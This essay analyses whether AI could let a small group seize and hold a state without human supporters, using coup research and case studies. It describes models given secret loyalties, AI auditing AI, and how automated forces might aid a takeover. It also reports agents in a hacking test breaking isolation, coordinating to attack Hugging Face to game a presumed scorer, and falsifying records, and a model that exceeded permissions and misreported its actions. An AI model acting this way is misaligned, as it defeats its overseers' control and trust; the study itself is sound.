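The arithmetic is also different for insiders, the people a new ruler has most reason to fear. They brought down about two thirds of the leaders in Svolik's count, and they number far fewer than a million. If a ruler watches 500 officers and 25 of them are plotting, a system with the same 99 percent accuracy would catch almost all the plotters and wrongly flag about five other officers, which he would probably accept without hesitation. But 99 percent accuracy would be hard to reach, because officers who know that he is listening will say nothing useful, and the system would have few past plots to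 learn from.

*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which heavy repression can leave the dictator's popularity unclear to the opposition as well as to him, so discontented people may not know how many others would join them. A ruler with enough loyal force can also survive being surprised. The knowledge problem makes a ruler's position less certain, but it doesn't prove that he needs human officials. Replacing them with software might even give him better information, since officials can send the capital good news to protect their careers, although the public would still hide its opinions.

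(Uncertainty is also a reason to be careful with the models of coalitions in the previous section. Félix, Duarte and colleagues, in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, object that most economic theories of autocracy leave out what dictators, supporters and opponents actually know. The rulers with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 could see exactly who would expel whom, which real juntas cannot.)

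### Workers, taxpayers and the value of being needed

In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some of their wealth and power because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) starts from this familiar account of democratisation and asks what would follow if AI and humanoid robots could do all the work. A country's output and military strength would no longer depend on the number, health and skills of its people. Its elite would then have no material reason to pay for schools, hospitals or the basic income that optimists expect to replace wages. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

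Military service used to give citizens similar leverage over their governments. Von Knebel notes that European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. One explanation is that governments offered the vote in return for willing recruits and higher taxes. Automated weapons would weaken that exchange, though governments might still need taxpayers to fund the weapons.

Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income instead of taxing their people. Such governments tend to be less responsive to citizens, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that taxed the profits of AI companies might come to resemble them.

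Libya was exporting large amounts of oil by the late 1960s, but a group of junior officers under Gaddafi still overthrew its king in September 1969. Oil had made the king less dependent on taxpayers but not on soldiers. Automating factories and offices would likewise leave a modern ruler dependent on soldiers, so evidence that workers have lost their leverage doesn't show that he is safe from a coup.

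Automation may leave some people with more influence than others. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, distinguishes full automation, where production needs no labour, from "quasi-automation", where AI replaces everyone except the most highly skilled. He thought quasi-automation more likely. Full automation would divide society into the owners of capital and everyone else. Under quasi-automation, the owners would still need engineers and managers, who could make demands.

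He is also less pessimistic than Carvalho about rich democracies. In his account, people accept democracy when they expect to gain more from it than from a dictatorship, after subtracting the resources needed to exclude others from power. AI may worsen inequality and make exclusion easier, but it also raises output, and elections push politicians to respond to people who are losing out. This pressure lasts only while elections continue, so it can make a seizure of power less likely but cannot help people after one succeeds.

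Carvalho raises a difficulty for the usurper too. A family that owns a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would then grow the family's food and clean its house. No sale takes place, so the state has nothing to tax. He also expects governments that lose income-tax revenue to strike a deal with the AI industry, which would gain a say over what they can finance. If so, a new ruler who no longer needed 50 million taxpayers might find that he needed five companies. (Whether such companies could do more than withhold money is a matter for the section on rival AI holders.)

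Rulers might keep paying citizens even after they no longer needed them. Von Knebel's review suggests that elites could offer basic services to secure their power, as Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies might be the most stable of all. These payments would count against the single-step claim if the ruler made them because he feared unrest. But he might instead pay because welfare was cheaper than policing, or out of generosity. To tell these motives apart, a reader would have to know what he expected to happen if he stopped paying.

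All four works describe people losing leverage over years, mostly through ordinary business decisions and before anyone plans a coup. They therefore best support the single-step claim in cases where automation comes before the seizure of power. They offer much less support for the idea that someone could take over a state that still employs people to do its work and be secure within a day.

### How far replacement had gone by late 2026

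No government in late 2026 could run its army, administration or economy without people. AI had taken over many tasks, but the test in this section is whether people still hold the posts and can still refuse to cooperate. Both can change much more slowly than the abilities of the best models.

The United States still has roughly 1.3 million people on active military duty, and China about 2 million. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that existing military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal. It also judged that military systems were neither autonomous enough nor common enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them. Von Knebel wrote in a July 2026 review that drones are unlikely to entirely replace human staff in the near term, but the two works the review cites for this are from 2010 and 2014.

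Iran is a more informative case than either. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke the dress code. Millions of people still protested in all 31 provinces in January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The regime survived by having men, some of them from foreign militias, fire live ammunition at protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras could not have replaced those men if enough of them had refused.

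China is a useful case for administration because it has invested heavily in automated control. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that since March 2022 its regulators have required major platforms to register algorithms that can influence public opinion. Rules for generative AI also require human review of politically sensitive functions. They find that AI works well for confirming the identity of a known suspect and for sorting leads that people then examine, but is much less reliable at picking out future troublemakers from a whole population. A government that wants each alert checked by a person still needs staff to do it.

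The share of national income that goes to workers roughly indicates how much the economy still needs them. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent in the United States and described it as stable for over a century. Boix cites a series that fell from about 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent after the mid-1980s. In both accounts, most income still went to workers, and a collapse since then would have been hard to miss. But the figure is an average, so it can't show whether a particular data centre or power station would keep running through a strike.

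Anyone seizing a state in 2026 would therefore have had to deal with human soldiers, officials and workers. Stories set in 2030 or later can depict a state where AI has replaced them, but they have to show when that happened.

### Replacement before the seizure or after it

If machines have taken over all the necessary work before the seizure, and obey the new rulers, the argument that rulers need no coalition applies from the first day. The rulers might still have enemies, but none whose help they need. If the machines replace people only after the seizure, that replacement is the consolidation phase. The rulers have to keep soldiers, officials and workers at their posts until the machines are ready, and everyone due to be replaced has a reason to act against the rulers before then.

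In an example with invented numbers, the commander of a garrison in the capital values his post at 10 for each year he holds it and expects to serve ten more years, so loyalty is worth 100 to him. If he joins a counter-coup, he has a 30 percent chance of keeping his post for all ten years and a 70 percent chance of a prison sentence, which he values at minus 10. Rebellion is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 10 = 23, so he stays loyal.

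Now he learns that robots will take over his garrison in two years, after which he expects nothing. Loyalty is then worth only 20, while rebellion is still worth 23. He does better to rebel now than to wait. If he serves one more year while robots take over half his garrison, and his chance of success falls to 15 percent, he gets 10 for the year plus 0.15 × 90 − 0.85 × 10, or 15 in all.

A pension of just 1 a year for the remaining eight years would make loyalty worth 28, enough to change the commander's mind. But this is Myerson's problem again, because once the robots are in place he cannot make the ruler pay.

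People who have a motive to act first don't always do so. The commander needs to know about the robots, believe they will work, and find others willing to move with him. A careful ruler would keep the delivery schedule secret and replace one unit at a time, starting with the soldiers nearest to him, and could tell each group that it would stay. Like the allies Svolik describes, the soldiers may not think any single step is worth risking their lives to stop.

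Replacing soldiers, officials and workers before a seizure of power avoids most of the resistance that replacing them afterwards could provoke. An officer who loses his command to a drone programme in peacetime has a grievance but no new ruler to overthrow. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival countries are doing it, because software is cheaper than staff, and because automation gives them more control. In one of Forethought's short scenarios, a popular president installs AI systems throughout the executive branch and requires them to prioritise his directives. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts let him continue.

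Like the leader of any gradual self-coup, that president would have consolidated his power before he openly broke the constitution. The phases merge instead when other people automate the state for ordinary reasons and a usurper who had no part in it then captures the systems. Capturing them also consolidates his power, which nobody who automated the state intended.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, which differ in whether AI has already replaced soldiers. Three require the state to have deployed autonomous forces already. A leader might command systems built to obey him, a developer might have made them secretly loyal, or an attacker might hack them. The fourth is to build a new robot force quickly and in secret. Its owner might take the capital, but he would have replaced nobody, and the old army would still have its soldiers and weapons.

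### The last 5 percent

Replacement will probably be incomplete for a long time, and a headline percentage can mislead about how much bargaining power people still have. If "95 percent automated" means that machines fill 95 of every 100 posts in each job and could cover the other five, the remaining people have little. If it means that machines do 19 of the 20 tasks in a chain and people must still do the twentieth, those people can halt the whole chain by refusing to work.

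Take such a chain, for example the supply of electricity to the capital, with 20 tasks from delivering fuel to balancing the grid. It is worth 100 a month to the ruler, and nothing if any task goes undone. Before automation, a separate group of 50 people performs each task. The ruler and the 20 groups are all indispensable, and if they divide the value equally, each of the 21 parties gets about 4.8. (Equal division is the standard solution in game theory, the Shapley value, when every party is equally necessary.)

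Then AI takes over 19 tasks, and the 950 people who did them drop out of the negotiation. Only the ruler and one group of 50 people are still needed, so each side can claim half. The ruler's share rises from 4.8 to 50, which explains why he would want to automate. But the remaining group's share also rises from 4.8 to 50, or from about 0.1 to 1 per person, so the ruler must now give each member more than ten times as much.

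Selectorate theory leads to the same conclusion. Automation reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs, but if the jobs still done by people require rare skills, it also shrinks the pool he can choose from. A ruler who needs 50 grid engineers and can find only 100 in the country gives up half his revenue, compared with about 1 percent in the earlier example.

The most plausible candidates are technicians. They match Boix's high-skilled workers under quasi-automation, and von Knebel notes that skilled people are still a bottleneck in AI development, though perhaps not for much longer.

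The engineers have leverage only while the ruler has no substitute for them, even a poor one. If an AI system could do the twentieth task badly and keep 80 percent of the electricity flowing, the engineers would add only the other 20 percent, and an equal split of that would give them 10 percent instead of 50. If the ruler had a month of fuel and spare parts and could train replacements in three weeks, he could wait out a strike. The engineers also have to act together, and 50 people are easier to organise than a thousand but also easier to watch, bribe or arrest.

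Defenders of the single-step claim can reply that a ruler doesn't have to bargain with people he can frighten. A small force of loyal machines might be enough, as a few battalions were in Forethought's account of past coups, because nobody would want to move first against it. It could protect the palace, block the roads out of the barracks and stand over the engineers at the control desk.

Fear can make people do even highly skilled work. The Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed the Tu-2 bomber in a prison design bureau after his arrest in 1937. But Stalin had been in power for over a decade by then and was secure enough to arrest his best designers. Threats from a ruler in his first week are weaker, because the power will fail if he shoots the only people who can balance the electricity grid. Skilled workers can also do their jobs slightly badly without a guard noticing, though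 an AI supervisor might notice.

The reply is stronger when the ruler only needs people to do nothing. Soldiers who stay in their barracks out of fear are as useful to him as soldiers who stay there out of loyalty, and they do no work that a supervisor would have to check. A small force could get him through the first days without bargaining, if the soldiers believed that it would fire and would still be working a week later.

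That belief depends on another chain of tasks. Robots need charging, repairs, spare parts, communications and software updates. If people still do any of these jobs, the force that is supposed to frighten everyone else relies on them for the last 5 percent of the work. Suppose the machines can run for 30 days without human help. The ruler then has 30 days to replace the technicians, win them over or make them work at gunpoint. If the technicians know this figure, they also know how long they have to hold out.

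## Who commands the AI systems and whether they obey

Even machines that repair and recharge themselves need someone to give them orders. The members of a group that uses AI to seize power may want different things once they have it, though people who write about AI-enabled coups often speak of "a small group" as if it had a single will.

When Stalin died in March 1953, a handful of his lieutenants took over the Soviet Union together. One of them, Lavrentiy Beria, ran the police, the secret police and their troops. The others feared he would use these forces against them, and in June Nikita Khrushchev and Georgy Malenkov had army officers arrest him at a meeting in the Kremlin. They could do this because the army did not answer to Beria. If he had also commanded an automated army, his colleagues would have had nobody to send to arrest him.

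### One commander, several, or one with engineers

Suppose three partners, A, B and C, seize a state whose soldiers and officials are already machines, and nobody outside the group can threaten them. Each partner's safety then depends on whose approval the machines need before they act.

If A alone commands the AI systems, he can dismiss B and C immediately. The single-step claim then holds as far as threats from people are concerned. B and C should have foreseen this, so A probably obtained sole command before they joined or without telling them.

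If any two members of a three-man junta can command the machines, each member has a reason to find an ally quickly. A and B can order C's arrest and, in the same order, change the rule so that the machines need approval from both of them. Each goes from a third of the power to half, and neither can expel the other. With human soldiers this pact would fail, because the stronger of the two would turn on the weaker once C was gone. Obedient machines would not act on an order from only one of them, so the pact would hold. C's best defence is to offer A or B the same pact first. A junta that was stable with human soldiers may therefore become unstable with robots.

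If the machines need all three approvals, nobody can use them against a partner, but any partner can block any order. C, for example, can refuse to approve an order against rioters until he gets the finance ministry. In general, if a group has n members and an order needs k approvals, any k members can act against the rest, and any n − k + 1 can block an order. Raising k makes the members safer from one another but gives each of them more bargaining power.

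(This kind of rule would also help with Myerson's problem of the plotter whose promises nobody believes. A could offer B a veto that the machines enforce, which B can trust more than a promise of a ministry. But then A can't dismiss B later.)

In the remaining arrangement, one person formally commands the machines, but several engineers can change them. An engineer who can retrain the army's AI might take control of the army, whereas a power engineer on strike can only withhold electricity. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines the AI systems that companies use internally and treats privileged access to them as a risk in its own right. It recommends that companies limit who may use these systems and set up two separate bodies to supervise their use. A usurper could copy these safeguards, but each supervisor he appointed would also gain some control over the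 machines.

| Who commands | Who can block an order | Who can turn the machines on a partner | When the group's own consolidation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Nobody else | The commander | At the seizure, if the machines obey |
| Any two of three | Any two | Any two | When two have expelled the third and fixed a new rule |
| All three jointly | Any one | Nobody | At the seizure, if no partner has other forces, though bargaining continues |
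| One person who depends on engineers | Engineers with access | The commander, or engineers with access | When he can replace the engineers or verify their work |

A quarrel between partners becomes a consolidation phase only when one of them could still use or alter the AI systems to remove another. Readers can check a written scenario for this by looking at who can add or delete names on the list of authorised commanders. If the group settled this before seizing power and nobody can change it alone, the phase may never occur.

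Forethought expects that AI could eventually do the engineers' work as well, leaving only a few senior leaders with access to the best systems. The commander would then no longer depend on engineers, but he would have to trust the AI that trained his other AI systems.

### Open and hidden loyalties

An AI system with singular loyalty openly puts its master's orders first, so other people can object before anyone deploys it. Two of Forethought's scenarios show how leaders might get such systems anyway. In one, an AI company builds a replacement for its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want to add ethical limits, but management argues that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical orders that are legal, which could include planting hidden loyalties in the next generation of models. In the other, an army under pressure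 from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. The robots carry out the head of state's illegal orders in some circumstances but not others. A ruler might seize power with such robots and still not know whether they would obey his next order.

In a secret loyalty scenario, a chief executive whose AI workforce already obeys him tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation builds its successor and passes the loyalty on. Eventually the army buys systems descended from these models, tests them carefully and finds nothing, because the company's AI has put great effort into making them pass.

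In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model without being noticed, because this took a lot of technical work and the deceptions that researchers had trained into models were basic and easy to discover. It expected automated AI research to make secret loyalties easier to plant, because few people would be watching. Detection methods should also improve, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

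A usurper with a secretly loyal army comes close to taking power, consolidating it and making it permanent in a single step, since he controls the army before anyone else knows about the coup. But others could use the same technique against him. Forethought names government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries among those who might plant a secret loyalty. If he captured an automated state, he did not build most of its systems, and his own success shows that somebody could subvert them, so he can't be sure that nobody else tried.

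A ruler with no human staff must use AI to check AI, because he can't check millions of decisions a day himself. Rulers have long set one secret service to watch another, but this works badly if both serve the same hidden master. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army's AI has a 5 percent chance of having a hidden loyalty, and that an independently built auditor has a 10 percent chance of missing it. The chance of an undetected hidden loyalty is then 0.5 percent. If the auditor is a copy of the army's AI, it probably shares any hidden loyalty, so the chance stays close to 5 percent.

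A usurper who wanted independent audits of his AI systems would have to rely on other people. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. A usurper might want to do the same, but he would then need those suppliers to keep cooperating. He would also find it harder than an elected government to bring in human inspectors, because many of the people qualified to inspect his systems would want him out of power.

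### Whether AI would take the place of disloyal subordinates

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that autocrats have usually had more to fear from their subordinates than from popular revolts, and that an autocrat who gives AI too much power may become its puppet. He compares such a ruler to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard from Rome. Harari also imagines a surveillance system warning a dictator that his defence minister is planning to kill him. The dictator may die if he ignores the warning, but always acting on such warnings would let the system decide whom he purges.

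Svolik's count of fallen leaders supports the historical half of this argument. The other half assumes that software would behave like Sejanus, who had ambitions of his own. The legal scholar Scott Veitch gives a reason to think it might in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. Authoritarian states control people with threats and appeals to loyalty, honour and sacrifice. AI agents can't go to prison or feel fear, and they can copy themselves or move elsewhere. They can only simulate loyalty, so in Veitch's view a regime cannot rely on it.

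The point about punishment is weaker than it looks. States punish officers partly because they can't reprogram them, whereas the owner of an AI system can retrain it, restore an earlier version or delete it, provided he notices the problem while he still controls the computers. Simulated loyalty may also be enough, because a robot guarding the palace keeps people out whether or not its loyalty is real. The risk for the ruler is that it might stop doing so in a situation nobody had tested.

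Defenders of the single-step claim could also argue that well-trained AI would be more loyal than any human officer. It has no family to enrich or career to protect, and a rival can't win it over with a government post. Forethought contrasts human staff, whose allegiance a leader must earn and maintain, with AI that its makers could build to be unwaveringly loyal. Once a ruler had tested one loyal system, he could copy it a million times.

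A successful coup would give him some evidence of this loyalty. If his AI could take over a country and then handed it to him, it passed up a chance to betray him. But a patient, disloyal system might do the same if a human figurehead were still useful to it in dealing with other governments. He would learn more from how the systems behaved once they no longer needed him, but discovering disloyalty then would be dangerous.

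One objection to the idea of disloyal AI is that a coup requires coordination, which might be as hard for a million copies of a model as for a million soldiers. Each copy would have its own task and information, and would have to guess what the others would do. But the copies share the same training, so each may be able to predict fairly well how the others will respond. Until 2026 there was little evidence on how large numbers of capable agents would behave if they found one another.

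### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, running copies of a model that each work through a long task by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave each other messages and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

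The agents were trying to pass the test. They believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent that raised this objection added that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and carried on. However, one agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from an account the agents had no right to use.

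These agents were overzealous, and nothing suggests that they wanted to replace OpenAI's management. That would only partly reassure a ruler. In September 1931 Japanese officers in Manchuria blew up a piece of railway track and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region without Tokyo's approval. They thought they were serving Japan. The cabinet couldn't control them and resigned in December.

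The agents organised themselves quickly, with 53 of them posting almost 1,200 messages within three hours of the first message on their main board. One became coordinator and, while it was active, gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. They also coordinated badly at times. One agent announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and another impersonated a fellow agent by mistake, after which some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Officers plotting a coup could rarely expect this much cooperation, but they also have to agree on who will rule afterwards, and the agents had no comparable prize to divide.

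No agent informed on the others, which is more worrying for a ruler. Human plotters have to fear that the next person they approach will report them. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and wrote, and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A ruler may be able to fix this weakness by training his systems to report wrongdoing and giving them a channel for it.

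The investigation also showed how hard it is to check AI without relying on AI. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI to review more than a million message-board entries, along with transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the researchers took some time to catch, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The researchers did not catch them lying but could not rule it out. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although all the falsifications the researchers found were small experiments.

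About 95 percent of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the company had deliberately switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test. OpenAI says, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also kept the power to switch its systems off. According to Fortune (2026), the company did not learn of the hack until a week after it happened, but it has since deactivated the research model.

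Other developers have had similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most came from an Anthropic model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It had also become better at completing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within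 limits.

A usurper would face the same trade-off. He would want AI that keeps pursuing its goal despite a court order or a locked door. But if he trains it to override limits set by other people, it may override his too.

More capable models have not always been less obedient. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Yet Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two results come from different tests and could both be right. A ruler choosing an AI for his army would have to judge which test more closely resembled the conditions of a coup.

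Monitoring of AI systems may be improving faster than their obedience. On 20 September an agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. Mint reports that an automated monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, compared with a week's delay in July. OpenAI had staff who could decide how to respond to the alert, but a ruler who had replaced everyone with AI would not.

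Future systems may obey much better. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will look for the cause of the problems and reward correct behaviour when it trains later versions of GPT-6. A scenario set in 2032 could therefore still include perfectly obedient AI, but its author should explain when and how developers achieved this, since they had not done so by 2026.

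### AI that puts the law above orders

AI systems that reliably obey orders help a usurper only if they obey his. Forethought recommends that developers train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and train the AI used in research to refuse requests to plant secret loyalties. Systems trained this way would refuse a usurper's orders, much as Berlin's civil servants refused Kapp's in 1920. Even if he held the capital, he might be unable to make payments or deploy robots.

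Writing such rules is hard, as Forethought acknowledges. In a constitutional crisis, authorities disagree about what the law is. An AI system may not know enough to tell whether an order is legal, and a leader with good AI advisers could craft a justification that the system accepts. Military commanders may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can overrule them. A developer could tell its systems to do nothing when in doubt, but in Davidson's example that inaction lets a small loyal force win.

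Law-following AI also offers less protection against a ruler who can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The government had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. An AI system that checked only whether parliament had passed the act with the required majority would have obeyed Hitler. A system that also checked whether the vote was free would have had reason to refuse, but its designers would have had to trust it with a judgement that many German judges and officials failed to make.

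A usurper who can't change the law but controls the models and the computers might retrain the AI systems to disregard it. Kapp had no way to do this with his clerks. Retraining may not even be necessary, because AI companies have often kept versions with few safeguards for internal use. Forethought therefore wants security measures that hold even against a company's own senior executives. If those measures hold, a usurper from outside the company has to find people who can retrain the systems, wait for them to finish, and test the result. If that takes three weeks, he must survive them with an army that won't fight for him and might still defend the government he overthrew.

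## How likely a counter-coup is in the first months

If a usurper needs three weeks to retrain an army's AI, or a year to build robots that can replace its soldiers, others could still remove him in that time. Past coups give some idea of how likely that is, although they all involved human soldiers.

### What the coup lists count

Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced the dataset with the seven-day rule in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They count 457 attempts in that period, of which 227 succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses a later version of the dataset, gives 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. Powell and Thyne have since tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced further substantial revisions.

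The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, covers a wider range of events. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The lists differ so much that any estimate of coup risk depends partly on which one the researcher used.

None of these totals is a count of counter-coups, and the seven-day rule hides the cases where a usurper falls in the first week, which may be the most dangerous. A plotter who takes the capital on Monday and loses it on Friday is recorded as the leader of a failed coup, not as a ruler who fell to a counter-coup, so studies of how long rulers last leave him out. In Benin on 7 December 2025, soldiers announced on state television that they had seized control, but allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* recounts that the government had regained it a day later. Part of the risk that a usurper faces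 is therefore recorded as failed coups, together with plots that never got beyond the barracks.

### Whether one coup leads to another

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. They found that poor countries had more coups and that, even after allowing for poverty, a coup made further coups more likely. This "coup trap" suggests that a new ruler has reason to fear a counter-coup from the start.

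Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, reached a result more favorable to the ruler, using data on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. For about their first three years, leaders who had taken power in a coup were less likely to lose it in another coup than leaders who had come to power in other ways. Sudduth argues that a successful coup shows how many armed people support the new ruler, so potential plotters expect to lose. As the months pass, this information goes out of date and plotting becomes more attractive again.

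For about their first six years in power, coup leaders in the same data were more likely than other dictators to remove officers who might threaten them. Dictators who had come to power in other ways purged least at the start, when they were most vulnerable. Sudduth thinks new coup leaders purge rivals because the threat to them is unusually low and they want to act before that changes. The political scientist Philip Roessler had argued that they do it because the threat is unusually high.

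Londregan and Poole's finding about countries and Sudduth's finding about rulers could both be right. A poor country with a divided army may have many coups, and each new coup leader there may still be safer in his first year than in his fourth. Both studies count only successful coups, so a ruler who barely survives a counter-coup attempt looks as safe in the data as one who never faced any. Sudduth's annual data also can't distinguish the risk in a ruler's second month from the risk in his eleventh.

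A later study by the same researcher and a colleague, *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018), is less reassuring. It followed 773 non-democratic leaders who took office between 1950 and 2016 and held it for at least a week. Coups that overturned the whole regime removed 66 of these leaders, and reshuffling coups, in which one member of the ruling group replaces another, removed 83.

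Leaders who had overthrown a whole regime were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who had taken over an existing one irregularly. But this protected them only from rebels, protesters and officers who wanted to overturn the new regime, not from their own colleagues. The estimates in Sudduth and Bell imply that, other things being equal, their odds of removal by insiders were highest in the first year and had roughly halved by the fourth, while their odds of removal by outsiders more than doubled.

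This fits Svolik's view that the danger from allies shrinks as a ruler becomes established. It fits less well with Sudduth's earlier finding that the risk starts low and then rises, but that study counted both kinds of coup together. The people who helped a new ruler defeat the old regime are probably a greater danger to him than that regime's supporters.

Recent African coups allow a rough check over months instead of years. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten that succeeded in the five years to December 2025, eight of them at least a year before that date. Another coup followed within a year in two of the eight cases, Mali and Burkina Faso. Colonel Assimi Goïta led both coups in Mali, so only Burkina Faso had a clear counter-coup. One or two out of eight is 12 to 25 percent, though a single extra case would change the figure a lot. The count also leaves out the war between Sudan's two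 top generals, which began 18 months after their coup.

### Nigeria, January and July 1966

Nigeria had eight coups between 1966 and 1993, according to TRT World's *1950 to 2023*, and the first two were about six months apart. On the night of 14 January 1966 a group of army majors, most of them Igbo from the south-east, killed the prime minister, two regional premiers and several senior officers. Many of the dead were northerners. The majors failed to take Lagos, then the capital, because the army's commander, Major General Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi, rallied the troops there. The remaining cabinet ministers then handed power to him.

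Ironsi was also Igbo. He detained the majors but did not try them, and many northern soldiers concluded that he sympathised with the majors. In May he abolished Nigeria's federal system, which had given the north its own government. Rumours spread through the barracks that Igbo officers were planning to kill the remaining northern officers.

Northern soldiers mutinied on the night of 28 July. The revolt began in the Abeokuta garrison and within hours reached the Lagos area and Ibadan, where Ironsi was staying. Troops under Major Theophilus Danjuma surrounded the house, took Ironsi away and killed him and his host. On 1 August Lieutenant Colonel Yakubu Gowon, a northerner and the army's chief of staff, became head of state.

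The mutineers succeeded largely because northerners made up most of the infantry. Ironsi was head of state, but he relied for protection on soldiers who thought he might be complicit in a plan to kill them.

### Burkina Faso, January and September 2022

On 24 January 2022 soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Sandaogo Damiba overthrew Burkina Faso's president, Roch Kaboré, whom they blamed for losing ground to jihadist insurgents. The army went on losing ground under Damiba. By September armed groups controlled nearly 40 percent of the country, according to Modern Ghana's *The Paradox Of Power*.

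Captain Ibrahim Traoré, an artillery officer who had supported the January coup, now made the same complaint about Damiba. His troops came from units that fought the insurgents, including the Cobras, and they were angry about poor equipment and late supplies. On 30 September they blocked roads in central Ouagadougou, the capital, and announced on state television that they had removed Damiba.

Damiba did not give up at once, and for two days it was unclear who was in charge. But most of the army did not defend him, and crowds turned out for Traoré. A photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) shows Traoré surrounded by supporters with Russian flags on 2 October, the day Damiba agreed to resign.

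Damiba fell after eight months and Ironsi after six. Both men had left the soldiers who would overthrow them in possession of their weapons, and in both countries officers well below the top of the army led the fighting. (I.e. a ruler who watches only his generals would have missed them.)

### Officers join the side they expect to win

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains how a captain with a few units could overthrow the head of an army. Singh's theory is based on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed.

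Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. An officer who hears gunfire in the capital usually can't tell who is winning. If he backs the loser, he may lose his career or his life. So he tries to join the side he thinks the other officers will join, and they are making the same guess about him.

Suppose a colonel values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at minus 30. If he doesn't care who rules, he should join the challenger whenever he thinks the challenger has a better than even chance. If he despises the ruler, so that helping to overthrow him would be worth 15 instead of 10, he should join whenever he puts the challenger's chance above 47 percent. His dislike of the ruler lowers the threshold by only three percentage points, while one convincing broadcast might change his estimate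 of the challenger's chance by 30.

A challenger therefore tries to make victory look inevitable. A review of the book in Australian Outlook describes how plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected, which Singh calls "making a fact". The review also notes that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. This fits the theory, because a general can convince people that the army is behind him more easily than a sergeant can.

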